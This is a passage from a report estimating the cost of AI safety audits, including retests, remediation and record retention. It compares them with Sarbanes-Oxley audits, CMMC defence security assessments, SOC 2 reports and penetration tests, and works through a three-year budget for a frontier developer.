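Logs of real use often contain personal data. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies may not keep personal data longer than they need it, and people can ask them to erase it. One exception covers data that EU or member state law requires a company to keep. It does not cover data kept only because of a promise to an auditor or an Illinois statute, though other exceptions may apply, such as the one for legal claims.

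OpenAI has already had to reconcile the two kinds of duty. In May 2025 a US court ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in *The New York Times*'s copyright case. OpenAI put the data in separate storage that only a small legal and security team could open. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

An auditor can avoid much of the problem by using invented people in test prompts and removing names from real logs before archiving them. Hashing each transcript separately also helps, because the developer can then delete one person's conversation, record the reason and leave the others verifiable. If a million transcripts are hashed as one file, deleting a single conversation makes the hash useless for all of them.

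Storage bills don't include any of this work, and the legal texts set retention periods but don't estimate the hours needed to comply. Suppose that each year the auditor spends 15 staff days assembling and indexing the file, and the developer spends ten days keeping the old model runnable and ten more on access requests and deletions. At $1,300 a day, those 35 days would cost $45,500. Storing the model and a million ordinary transcripts for the year would add about $1,200.

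## Financial audits: what fee data show

US listed companies must publish what they pay their auditors each year, so financial audits have the long cost record that AI audits lack. The most relevant part of that record concerns internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts reliable, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also record it. An auditor who tests these controls examines how a company works, much as an AI auditor does when reviewing a developer's release procedures.

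Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the management of every public company to assess its internal controls each year and report whether they work. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to test the controls and report on them too. Exemptions from 404(b) cover companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, somewhat larger companies with revenue below $100 million, and many newly listed companies for up to five years.

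### What companies pay their auditors

The median company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, paid $7.96 million for its audit in the 2024 financial year, according to *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value* by FERF, a research foundation for finance executives. The mean was $12.2 million because a few very large companies paid far more. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) reports $18.7 billion in audit fees for 2025 across all 6,674 companies that reported them, an average of about $2.8 million.

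Smaller companies pay less in dollars but more in proportion to their size. FERF found that audit fees were 0.116 percent of revenue at companies with revenue of $1 billion to $5 billion and 0.057 percent at larger ones. The gap was wider in government figures from 2006. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 per $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents.

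Part of any audit takes about the same work whatever the client's size, and this would also be true of AI audits. A $500,000 audit would cost 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, but only 0.0025 percent for one with revenue of $20 billion.

### What the test of controls adds

A company's accounts don't list the price of a 404(b) test separately, because the auditor examines the controls and the financial statements together and charges one fee. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimated the price from the change in total fees when companies lost their exemption from the test.

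GAO searched 8,085 companies in the SEC's database and found 539 that had lost the exemption in 2020, 2021 or 2022 and had not already been paying for the test voluntarily. It drew 102 at random and found fee data for 98. The median fee rose by $80,000 in the year before the exemption ended, by $219,000 (13 percent) in the year it ended, and by $47,000 in the year after. Some companies pay for a trial before the test is required, which may explain the early rise. Levi and colleagues suggest the same kind of trial to developers in Illinois.

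Companies often lose the exemption because they have grown, and bigger companies pay higher audit fees anyway. GAO therefore also ran a regression that controlled for revenue and general changes from year to year, and found that fees were 19 percent higher without the exemption. All 96 companies in the regression had changed status, so GAO could observe each one with and without the exemption. The design is sensible, but revenue is a rough measure of a company's complexity, and GAO warns that the results don't generalise to all public companies.

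Adding a review of an AI developer's controls would probably cost more than 13 or 19 percent of the price of model testing. The financial auditors in GAO's sample already knew the companies and were examining their accounts. An AI evaluator who has only tested a model through its API would have to learn how the developer works from the beginning.

### The first year and the years after

Fees rose much more when Section 404 was new. GAO cites a peer-reviewed study by Kinney and Shepardson (2011), which found that between 2004 and 2007, audit fees rose more than 50 percent in the year a company lost its exemption, compared with about 8 percent at companies already subject to the requirement.

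*The Materially Weak* (Grothe, Goodwin and colleagues, 2007), a report from the investor advisory firm Glass Lewis, compared total fees before and after the rule took effect.

| Companies | 2003, before Section 404 | 2004, first year | 2005, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,160 subject to Section 404 | $5.12 billion | $8.51 billion | $8.51 billion |
| 2,532 not yet subject to it | $2.24 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.17 billion |

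Audit fees at companies subject to Section 404 rose 66 percent in the first year. Fees at the other companies rose 23 percent, so the rule explains only part of the increase. By the second year, the two groups' total growth differed by 25 percentage points.

If most of the first-year increase had been for set-up work, fees should have dropped in 2005, but they stayed level. In GAO's more recent sample, fees rose slightly again in the year after the change. An AI developer can reasonably hope that its auditor's fee will level off after the first year, but has little reason to budget for a large fall. GAO reported in 2013 that the cost of the auditor's test had declined since 2004 for companies of all sizes. However, the PCAOB had replaced its standard in 2007 to remove procedures it considered unnecessary, so the cost may have fallen partly because auditors had less to do.

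The company's own spending is more likely to fall. Grothe and colleagues compare the first-year bill to the cost of repairing a car after five years without a service. US law had required adequate accounting controls since 1977, but many companies had neglected them. A developer that has never kept proper records of its release decisions would face a similar backlog.

Costs can also rise again later. A member of one company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its audit, told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The company's fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, and the member blamed the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their inspection approach had changed since 2007. This is one company's account, but it suggests that audit fees can rise even when the standard stays the same.

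### Outside fees and internal labour

The best breakdown comes from a survey by Alexander and colleagues (2013), which GAO cites. It gives average Section 404 costs for roughly the 2007 and 2008 financial years, from 1,454 responses.

| Cost | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee for Section 404 work | $676,000 | 48% |
| Internal labour | $434,000 | 31% |
| Outside consultants | $208,000 | 15% |
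| Other expenses | $83,000 | 6% |

For every dollar companies paid the auditor, they spent another $1.07 on other costs. At that ratio, a company that paid an auditor $500,000 for an AI audit would spend about $536,000 on other costs. The true ratio may be higher, since GAO notes that companies may not fully count the time staff spend answering auditors and finding documents.

Internal costs rise with a company's complexity. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, also cited by GAO, they averaged about $700,000 at companies with one location and about $1.6 million at those with ten or more. A developer with several research sites and cloud providers might similarly spend more, because its staff would have to collect records from each one.

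Companies that face the rule can forecast much higher costs than these averages suggest. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. The company benefits from the exemption, though it may also know its own business best. GAO found a median fee increase of only 13 percent.

### What a serious fault does to the bill

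A material weakness is a fault or combination of faults in a company's controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in its accounts will go unnoticed. A company with even one material weakness can't describe its controls as effective. The auditor may also have to check more of the accounts directly, since it can't rely on the faulty control.

Grothe and colleagues found that, among companies subject to Section 404, those that had disclosed a material weakness or corrected published accounts paid higher audit fees. In 2005 these companies paid 0.10 percent of revenue, compared with 0.07 percent for the rest. But they had also paid more in 2003, at 0.06 percent compared with 0.04 percent, so they may simply have been harder to audit. Their fees grew by 72.5 percent over the two years, ten percentage points more than fees at the other companies.

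Audit fees seem to fall as companies fix their weaknesses. Olbrich (2025) found this pattern in a published bachelor's thesis with 450 observations. The saving probably varies a good deal, and the company still has to pay for the repairs.

A first audit often finds something to repair. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* reports that 28.4 percent of companies whose auditors first tested their controls in 2021 reported ineffective controls, up from 20.9 percent in 2020. Results usually improve with practice. Compliance Week reported that the share of larger companies with ineffective controls fell from 16.9 percent in the first year of Section 404 to 7.9 percent in the fourth.

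Some companies take much longer to fix a weakness. Moss Adams' *Trends in Public Company Material Weaknesses* (2025) found that over 60 percent of reports of ineffective controls came from companies that had filed one before. They may have had a new weakness each time, but many repairs evidently take more than a year or don't work. Grothe and colleagues also counted 55 companies that passed their first test and failed the next. An AI developer should therefore budget the most for remediation in the first year and keep a smaller reserve after that.

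### A paid retest: AS 6115

A company that has fixed a material weakness can wait for the next annual audit to confirm the fix or, under the PCAOB's *AS 6115*, pay its auditor for an earlier opinion on whether the weakness still exists. This earlier opinion is the closest thing in financial auditing to a paid retest of an AI system.

Before the auditor can give an opinion, management has to name the controls it believes have cured the weakness, choose the date by which they worked, evaluate them and document the evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor can't complete the engagement. Otherwise, the auditor tests whether each control, including older ones the repair depends on, is well designed and whether staff use it properly. The opinion covers only that weakness on that date, not the company's controls as a whole.

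How long retesting takes depends on the weakness. An auditor can test a daily check fairly quickly, but usually has to wait until the end of a quarter or year to test a control that staff use only then. If the weakness affected how the company estimates its unpaid debts, the auditor would normally have to check the estimates as well as the procedure.

Some faults are too broad for this kind of retest. If a company's control environment is generally poor, management and the auditor may be unable to list everything it affects, and checking whether it has been fixed should wait for the full annual audit. An AI audit could use a narrow retest for a filter that misses uploaded files, but probably not for a model's general tendency to mislead users.

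Changing auditors can also make the retest more expensive. A new auditor must first study the relevant controls and ask the previous auditor why it reported the weakness. The new auditor may then conclude that it can't give an opinion without auditing all the controls. If the repair fails the retest, the company can try again and re-engage the auditor, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 4* (2006). The company would then pay for a second retest.

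There appears to be no regular public count of how often companies buy these reports, and published fee totals don't show their price. Demand looked weak from the start. Only two of the 30 comment letters on the proposal came from companies, according to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 4*. Board member Daniel Goelzer hoped companies would use the new option "sparingly" (Accounting Today, *PCAOB Releases Internal Controls Standard*). In his *Statement on Auditing Standard No. 4* (2005), he added that investors could often accept management's assurance without the extra cost of an auditor's opinion.

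Companies may skip an optional retest because they already disclose repairs in their quarterly reports and will have another annual audit within a year. AI developers would have similar reasons to skip one. But a year is a long time to leave a dangerous fault unchecked in a model that millions of people use, so a contract or law that relies on retests should probably make them compulsory.

### How far the comparison holds

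Financial and AI audits can both follow a yearly cycle in which the auditor reuses what it learned before, and both take more work when the client is large or risky. *Asymmetric Audit Fee Adjustment under Uncertainty* (2026), a preprint on US listed companies from 2010 to 2022, found that fees rose about 1.06 percent for each one-point increase in the client's risk score.

Financial audits and AI audits differ most in their standards. Accounting rules specify how to record a sale or a debt, and the PCAOB specifies how to audit the result. AI auditors still have to work out many of their own criteria, so two quotes may cover very different work.

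Financial auditing also has many more trained people than AI auditing. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents US public company auditors, reported that 855 firms had recently performed examinations under the AICPA's standards. These examinations cover subjects other than a company's financial statements but provide the same level of assurance as a financial audit. Brundage and colleagues list the need for more AI auditors among the most urgent challenges in their field.

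FERF reports that organisations that asked for competing bids cut their audit fees by 25 to 30 percent, even if they kept the same auditor, though that result comes from a survey of only 95 people. The four largest accounting firms still collect 69 percent of US audit fees, according to Ideagen. A frontier developer has far fewer qualified evaluators to choose from, so it would struggle to bargain in the same way.

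AI systems also change faster than accounting controls. A company may check its bank balance the same way for years, so its auditor can reuse last year's plan with small changes. A frontier developer may need new tests, and the computing power to run them, after every major release, so its audit costs may not level off in the second year.

Audit fees also exclude the cost of supervising auditors. The PCAOB inspects accounting firms and can punish poor work, and listed companies help fund it through a separate levy. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would need funding in addition to the cost of the audits.

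### Why a dearer audit may not be a better one

Fee data are good evidence of what companies pay for audits and how the price changes with size, risk and new rules, but they are a poor measure of audit quality. An auditor may charge more because it tests more, but also because its hourly rates are higher, the client's records are disorganized or the client didn't negotiate.

Researchers often judge audit quality by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Olbrich found no significant relationship between unusually high or low fees and the chance of a restatement. This does not support the idea that paying more buys more reliable accounts, though a sample of 450 could easily miss a modest effect.

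Measures of quality can also disagree. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the rate of material restatements that US audit quality seems to have reached historically high levels. Yet PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in about 40 percent of the audits they examined in 2022, more than in either of the two previous years (SEC, 2024). Both findings can be right, because an auditor can skip required work on accounts that happen to be correct.

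Restatement rates don't clearly show a benefit from the 404(b) test. According to SEC figures in GAO's study, an average of 2.5 percent of the smallest companies, which were exempt from the test, made a material restatement each year from 2014 to 2016. The average was 2.7 percent for the next size group, which had to have the test. Both figures exclude emerging growth companies, which are mostly younger, are also exempt, and had a rate of 4 percent. These rates don't isolate the test's effect, because the companies differ in other ways and an auditor who looks harder may find more errors to correct.

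There is better evidence that an outside test reveals things management hasn't reported. Grothe and colleagues note that when Section 404 took effect, about 95 percent of the companies that disclosed material weaknesses had told investors, right up to the quarter before the audit, that their controls were effective. But auditors also miss a lot. GAO cites a 2023 study in which 66 percent of 53 companies that later restated their accounts had received a favourable opinion on their controls.

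A very low price may be a warning of reduced testing. Grothe and colleagues believe that pressure on fees in the 1980s and 1990s led auditors to test less, sometimes checking only about a third of a company's controls each year. A developer choosing between AI audits at $400,000 and $600,000 should compare the planned hours, access and number of test runs before comparing prices.

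## Security assessments: official cost models and retest rules

Published audit fees show what companies pay in total, but not how much time each stage takes. The final rule for CMMC, the US defence department's scheme for checking contractors' security, lists the staff, hours and hourly rates the department expected at each stage (32 CFR Part 170; Department of Defense, 2024).

CMMC has three levels, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). At Level 1, companies that hold ordinary contract information check themselves every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements and covers information that is sensitive but not classified. Some Level 2 companies check themselves every three years, while those with defence-related information must hire an accredited assessment firm. Level 3 adds 24 requirements to protect against sophisticated attackers, and government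 staff assess the company. At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

Because the department suspended the outside-assessment phase before it began, its figures are forecasts for a programme that has never run at full scale.

### Which systems the assessor examines

A contractor can have its whole network assessed or only an enclave, a separate part of the network that holds the sensitive information. At Level 2, section 170.19 of the regulation sorts equipment into the following categories by its contact with that information.

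| Equipment | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| Handles the sensitive information | Checks it against all the requirements |
| Protects those systems, such as a firewall | Checks it against the relevant requirements |
| Could handle the information, but company policy forbids it | Reads the documentation and may make a limited check |
| Specialised, such as factory machinery or test equipment | Reads the documentation |
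| Cannot handle the information and is kept separate | Nothing |

Under the regulation, a limited check must also not materially increase the length or cost of the assessment. This makes quotes more predictable but discourages assessors from following up suspicions.

A company doesn't fully control the scope of its assessment. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that large contractors have demanded Level 2 from small suppliers that don't currently need the sensitive information, in case they need it later. Officials who label too much information as sensitive also bring more systems and employees into the assessment.

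Under the scheme, a company needs a new assessment after a significant change to its network's design or boundary, such as one caused by a merger. If it adds computers inside the existing boundary and follows its security plan, the yearly affirmation is enough.

### What each stage should cost

The table gives the department's estimate for an outside Level 2 assessment, in 2023 dollars, with hours in brackets.

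| Stage | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $20,699 (94) | $26,264 (282) |
| Company's part in the assessment | $45,509 (192) | $28,600 (328) |
| Reporting | $2,851 (12) | $2,712 (24) |
| First affirmation | $1,459 (12) | $2,712 (24) |
| Assessment firm's fee | $31,234 (120) | $52,056 (200) |
| **First year** | **$101,752 (430)** | **$112,345 (858)** |
| Affirmations in years two and three | $2,918 (24) | $5,424 (48) |
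| **Three years** | **$104,670** | **$117,768** |

The small company spends fewer hours on the assessment but pays more per hour. The department assumes that the small company outsources its IT and needs the provider's help, at $260.28 an hour, while a larger company uses its own IT staff, at $36.32 to $97.49 an hour. Over the whole assessment, the small company pays its provider about $45,800, more than it pays the assessor.

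The small contractor spends another $2.26 in the first year for each dollar of the assessor's fee, and the larger company spends another $1.16. The larger company's ratio is close to the $1.07 that companies reported for Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An AI start-up that rents its infrastructure and outsources its security might be closer to the small contractor's ratio, because its suppliers would charge for answering the auditor's questions.

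An outside assessment also adds costs beyond the assessor's fee. A small company that assesses itself at Level 2 would spend $37,196 over three years, $67,474 less than with an outside assessment. The fee accounts for less than half of that difference. Most of the rest is extra time spent preparing for the outside assessors and working with them.

At $260.28 an hour, a security assessor costs about $2,080 for an eight-hour day, including the firm's overheads and profit. This is 60 percent more than the $1,300 a day assumed earlier for an AI evaluator, which includes overheads but no profit. A developer that hires a commercial auditor will probably pay more than $1,300 a day, especially since experts in frontier models are scarcer than security assessors.

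### The 180-day limit and the second check

A company that misses a few requirements in an outside Level 2 assessment can correct the result without starting again. During the assessment and for ten business days afterwards, it can show the assessor new evidence that it meets a requirement, if the assessor hasn't yet delivered the findings. This is the cheapest kind of retest because the assessor still knows the system and the assessment is still open.

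A company with remaining gaps may qualify for a conditional status. It needs at least 88 of 110 points, according to the consulting firm Elevate Consult, and some controls must already be in place, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The company lists the permitted gaps in a plan of action and has 180 days to close them.

A closeout assessment covers only the requirements in that plan. Under section 170.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an accredited firm must do the closeout after an outside assessment. If the company assessed itself, it can do its own closeout. If a company doesn't close the gaps in time, its conditional status expires.

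The department gives no price for the closeout at Level 2. At Level 3, it estimates $3,394 for a larger company (9 percent of its assessment cost at that level) and $1,869 for a small one (21 percent). These figures cover only the company's own time, because government staff do the checking. The small company's estimate lists 48 hours of a specialist's time, but the price matches only four.

A rough estimate for a Level 2 closeout that checks ten requirements is $2,800. The assessor's 120 hours at a small company come to about 1.1 hours per requirement, so ten would take about 11 hours. The real fee would probably be higher, since the assessor has to schedule the visit and file the same kinds of data as the first time. Even at three times that price, a closeout would cost far less than missing the deadline, because a company that had to repeat the whole assessment could pay most of the $101,752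 again.

Early results suggest that few companies fail outright. ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025) shows that 269 of the 277 outside assessments completed by July 2025 were successful. But these companies sought assessment before the requirement took effect, so they were probably better prepared than the rest.

### The costs the estimate leaves out

For Levels 1 and 2, the department counted only the cost of proving compliance, which is what CMMC adds. It left out the cost of implementing and maintaining the security requirements and closing gaps because, it said, older rules already required this work, from 2016 for Level 1 and from the end of 2017 for Level 2. It also assumed that every company passes on the first attempt, at least conditionally.

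This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of a new rule, but it works poorly for planning a company's spending, because a contractor that never installed the required controls has to pay for them now, whichever rule is responsible. Many contractors may be in that position. CSIS cites a 2022 review by the department's inspector general in which all ten research contractors examined were breaking the security standards.

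Washington Technology's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026) attributes much of the surprise to companies that are still installing controls while preparing for the assessment, and so combine the two kinds of cost. It adds that the official figures omit practice assessments, gap analyses and consulting beforehand. The last point is a little harsh, since the department includes 40 hours of outside help with a small company's preparation.

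Level 3 shows how much the exclusion matters, because the department had to price its 24 extra requirements, which were new. It estimated that a larger company would spend $21.1 million to put them in place and $4.12 million a year to maintain them, or about $33.5 million over three years. The Level 3 assessment and affirmations over the same period would cost $44,445, or 0.13 percent of that. For a small company, the requirements would cost about $4.2 million and the assessment $12,802. Level 3 is an extreme case because it requires expensive measures such as a security operations centre, and few contractors need it.

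The US Small Business Administration gives a much higher total for ordinary certification. It estimates that compliance can cost a small company up to about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment (SBA, 2026). It gives no breakdown, but CSIS attributes much of the gap between this and the department's estimate to the cost of fixing security weaknesses.

Repairs may not explain the whole difference. If both SBA figures are for Level 2, they cover the same security requirements, yet the outside assessment adds $205,200, about three times the $67,474 difference in the department's estimate. SBA therefore seems to expect the assessment itself to cost much more than the department does, though the reason is unclear without its calculations.

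### What contractors have actually paid

Nobody appears to have published a dataset of actual CMMC bills. The US Department of Defense raised its cost estimates after companies said those for the first version of the scheme were too low. It added outsourced computing, consultants, more preparation time and a senior manager's review. The new estimates are given to the dollar, but the hours used to calculate them are still expert judgements.

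The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, later told reporters that going ahead with Phase 2 could cost smaller companies more than $7 billion a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. She also said that over 100,000 companies needed outside assessments. That works out to roughly $70,000 per company per year, or $210,000 over a three-year certificate. This is twice the department's 2024 estimate but about a third of SBA's $593,800, which suggests that SBA's figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical bill. Davies's figure is itself a forecast, and it is unclear what it includes.

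A shortage of assessors could also have pushed fees above the forecast. GAO reports that the scheme had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. If 100,000 companies each needed 120 assessor hours every three years, the work would take four million hours a year. Working 1,800 hours a year each, the 633 assessors could supply about 1.1 million. The gap is large, although other certified professionals can help on assessment teams.

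The responses to the department's review may contain better data. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that contractors sent more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, and that more than half of respondents supported the pause. Some presumably gave their own costs, though companies that want lighter rules have a reason to give their highest figures. By late October the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

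### California's estimate for yearly audits

California's cybersecurity audit rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require certain businesses that handle personal data to have an audit every year. Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California’s new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026) notes that the rules focus on whether security controls work, not just whether a company has written policies.

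In July 2024, before formally proposing the rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that 25,352 businesses would need an audit and would spend a total of $2.06 billion on audits in the first year, an average of about $81,000 each. The agency expected costs to vary widely between businesses, so this average is not a typical price. It also described the estimates as subject to change.

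A critique on the website of CalChamber (2024), a business group, argues that the state's later estimate of $2.1 billion is still too low because it covers only employees' wages and payments to contractors, and leaves out how consumers and businesses would respond to the rules. Those responses matter for the state's economy, but a company budgeting for an audit needs to know the direct costs. For that purpose, a more serious problem is that the estimate doesn't appear to include repairs.

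The spending will also be more spread out than a single first-year total suggests. The first audit certifications are due in 2028, but many companies have until 2029 or 2030, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Adopts Regulations on Cybersecurity Audits*.

California's average is more than twice the $34,900 a year that the department estimates a small contractor would spend on CMMC. The gap is partly because California requires a full audit every year and CMMC only every third year. The businesses also differ in size, so the comparison is weak evidence of which audit is better value.

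### SOC 2: controls over a period

A CMMC assessment mainly shows whether controls are in place at the time of the visit. Davies has said the scheme should rely less on such checks. In the private sector, the usual evidence for a longer period is a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which an independent accounting firm writes under AICPA standards. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the client can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing.

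A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. For example, a company may have a rule to close a departing employee's account within a day. A Type 2 auditor might choose 25 of the 200 people who left during the period and check when the company closed each account. If three accounts stayed open for a week, the report lists them as exceptions.

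Repairing a fault in month eight doesn't remove the exceptions it caused in month three. The company can describe the repair, but showing that the new procedure works requires a further period without exceptions, so this kind of retest takes months however much the company pays. Accounting firms set their own fees, and two quotes may differ because one covers three months of security controls and the other covers a full year of all five subjects.

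This method would suit an AI developer's procedures, such as a rule that staff must run a safety evaluation before they use a new model internally. The auditor could sample the year's new models and check that each evaluation was run before the model was first used. The method would work less well for the models' behaviour, because tests of one version are weak evidence about the next.

### Penetration tests and compulsory repeats

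In a penetration test, the client authorises testers to attack its systems as a criminal might and to report how they got in. The contract normally names the systems, dates and permitted methods. The work is similar to red-teaming an AI model, and the price depends mostly on the testers' time.

At the defence department's rate for outside security labour, two people testing a system for five days would cost roughly $20,800. If one of them spent two more days checking the repairs, the retest would add about $4,200, or a fifth of the original price. These durations are assumptions, and a large network could take many times longer.

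GAO reports that the National Security Agency offers defence contractors free automated penetration testing of their internal networks, and more than 500 were using it in August 2025. The government pays for the testing, so this isn't a market price, but the service shows that a public body can supply a standard test to many companies at once.

The payment-card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, requires businesses that handle card data to have a penetration test at least every 12 months and after any significant change. They must correct the exploitable weaknesses the testers find, then repeat the test to verify the corrections. Significant changes include new equipment in the part of the network that handles card data and changes to how the data flows through it.

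The standard sets no fixed deadline for these corrections. The business decides how urgent each one is based on its own risk assessment, which is more flexible than CMMC's 180 days but easier to abuse. The standard also sets no limit on the number of retests, so a quote for a single test is incomplete. A buyer should ask whether the price includes a retest and what a second retest would cost.

### Line by line with an AI safety audit

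| Budget line | Security assessment | AI safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Follows the protected information through the network | Has to cover models, uses and company decisions, with no agreed boundary |
| Access | Records, interviews and demonstrations | May add model weights, unreleased models and large computing credits |
| First testing | Fixed requirements, such as CMMC's 110 | Criteria and tests that the auditor may have to design |
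| Remediation | Often a known product or procedure | May require retraining, with side effects |
| Retest | Usually the failed items only | Many runs, and broad tests after retraining |
| Retention | Files and a record that nobody has altered them | The same, plus an old model that still runs |

Scoping a security assessment costs less than scoping an AI safety audit, partly because a company can reduce how much of its system needs assessing. A contractor that moves its sensitive files into an enclave can leave the rest of its network out of the assessment. An AI developer can't isolate a dangerous ability so easily, because the same weights may serve a chatbot, a coding agent and thousands of customers' products.

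The fixed requirements also save assessors a lot of work. At the department's rate, the low AAL-1 estimate of $300,000 would buy about 1,150 hours, nearly six times the 200 that a CMMC assessor spends at a larger company. Some of the $300,000 may go on computing, but much of the difference probably pays for designing tests and interpreting results without a standard to follow.

Security assessments and AI safety audits differ most in retesting. If a tester got in through an unpatched server, one or two attempts after the repair will usually show whether that route is closed. Showing that a model's failure has been fixed may take hundreds of runs in which it doesn't recur.

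CMMC's closeout can be narrow because fixing one gap rarely creates another. Adding a second login step, for example, won't normally weaken the company's encryption. But retraining a model to fix one fault can cause others, which a closeout limited to the original fault could miss.

The three-year certificate would be a poor fit for AI safety audits. The department estimates that a small contractor spends 97 percent of the three-year cost in the first year, and no outsider has to check the contractor's controls again until the certificate expires. A developer that released a model every 75 days would release about 14 more before its next assessment.

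A repair deadline would be more useful, because the Illinois Act has none, but 180 days is too long for a frontier model. A developer on that schedule would release two more models before the deadline, and the auditor might be checking the repair of a model that few customers still use.

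## A three-year budget worked through, and the dispute over who should pay

The two budgets below combine figures from related kinds of work. One is for a frontier developer that has a company-wide audit and makes two material changes each year. The other is for a smaller firm that certifies a single AI agent. A "reported" amount is one that someone measured or paid, an "estimated" amount comes from experts, officials or a survey, and an "assumed" amount is a guess needed to complete the sum.

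### A frontier developer

Suppose the developer has revenue of $500 million, the Illinois threshold, and spends $50 million a year running its models. Each cell gives the low and high case in thousands of dollars.

| Budget line | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping (developer's staff) | 64–320 | 32–320 | 32–320 | Assumed share of an estimate |
| Access: staff and outside help | 576–2,880 | 288–2,880 | 288–2,880 | Year 1 estimated; later low figures assumed |
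| Access: computing credits | 400–4,000 | 400–4,000 | 400–4,000 | Low reported, high assumed |
| First testing (auditor's fee) | 1,000–3,000 | 1,000–3,000 | 1,000–3,000 | Estimated |
| Retests | 600–3,700 | 400–2,220 | 400–2,220 | Run prices reported, the rest assumed |
| Retention | 50–150 | 50–150 | 50–150 | Assumed |
| **Total without remediation** | **2,690–14,050** | **2,170–12,570** | **2,170–12,570** | |
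| Remediation | 552–5,104 | 526–5,052 | 526–5,052 | Assumed |
| **Total with remediation** | **3,242–19,154** | **2,696–17,622** | **2,696–17,622** | |

Over three years, the developer would spend $7.0 million to $39.2 million without remediation, or $8.6 million to $54.4 million with it.

The low fee is the AAL-2 estimate from Brundage and colleagues. The high fee is $3 million, an interpretation of their "several million dollars" for AAL-3. The fee covers the auditor's work on scoping and access, so the scoping and access lines contain only the developer's costs. The fee is the same in all three years because financial audit fees did not fall after the first year of Section 404.

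Companies subject to Section 404 spent 64 cents on internal labour for every dollar they paid the auditor, or $1.07 including consultants and other expenses. The low case uses 64 cents and halves the result after the first year because the developer can then reuse contracts and documents. The high case uses $1.07 throughout. A tenth of this spending goes to scoping and the rest to access.

The low figure for credits is what Wijk and colleagues used in six days at OpenAI, and the high figure is what 60 days would use at the same rate.

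In the low case a retest costs about $100,000, which pays for 299 runs at $168 each and 300 new test cases. In the high case it costs $370,000, because each run costs $429 and takes an expert half a day to review. The auditor finds four faults in the first year and two in each later year. Every material change and every attempted fix needs a retest, and in the high case every fix fails once.

An attempted fix takes ten staff days, which cost $13,000. Nearly all the remaining remediation cost comes from running one new safeguard, which adds 1 percent to the developer's computing in the low case and 10 percent in the high case. Neither case includes retraining a large model, which could cost more than everything in the table.

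### What moves the total

The next table starts from the low case and changes one assumption at a time. Totals are for three years, in millions of dollars.

| Change to the low case | Without remediation | With remediation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Credits of $4 million a year instead of $400,000 | 17.8 | 19.4 |
| Broader scope: a $3 million fee, with staff time in proportion | 15.6 | 17.2 |
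| Retests that must rule out a 0.1% failure rate instead of 1% | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| Half a day of expert review for every test run | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Five material changes a year instead of two | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Every fix fails once | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| Three times the retention cost | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| A safeguard that adds 10% to computing instead of 1% | 7.0 | 22.1 |

Computing and scope have the largest effect on the cost of the audit itself. The credits are valued at list price. If usage costs the developer half that, the cost falls from $17.8 million to $11.8 million.

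Extra retests and failed fixes each add only 11 to 13 percent to the budget because a retest is fairly cheap in the low case. If the auditor has to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent, each failed fix adds about $550,000 in retesting. The two sides should therefore agree in the contract on how strict a retest must be before they negotiate how many to allow. Evidence retention has little effect on the total in any version of this budget.

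Once remediation is included, the total depends more on the safeguard's running cost than on any other assumption. A developer that spent ten times as much on computing would pay ten times as much to run the same safeguard, but its audit fee would probably rise much less.

### Cost as a share of revenue

For a developer at the Illinois threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue and $10 million is 2 percent. The first year of this budget would cost that developer 0.5 to 2.8 percent of revenue without remediation and 0.6 to 3.8 percent with it. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the same year without remediation would cost 0.01 to 0.07 percent.

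A developer just above the threshold could spend much less and still comply, because Illinois does not require the auditor to test models. If it paid $500,000 for a review based on documents and interviews, and about as much for its own staff and other costs, it would spend roughly $1 million a year, which is also the maximum fine for a first violation.

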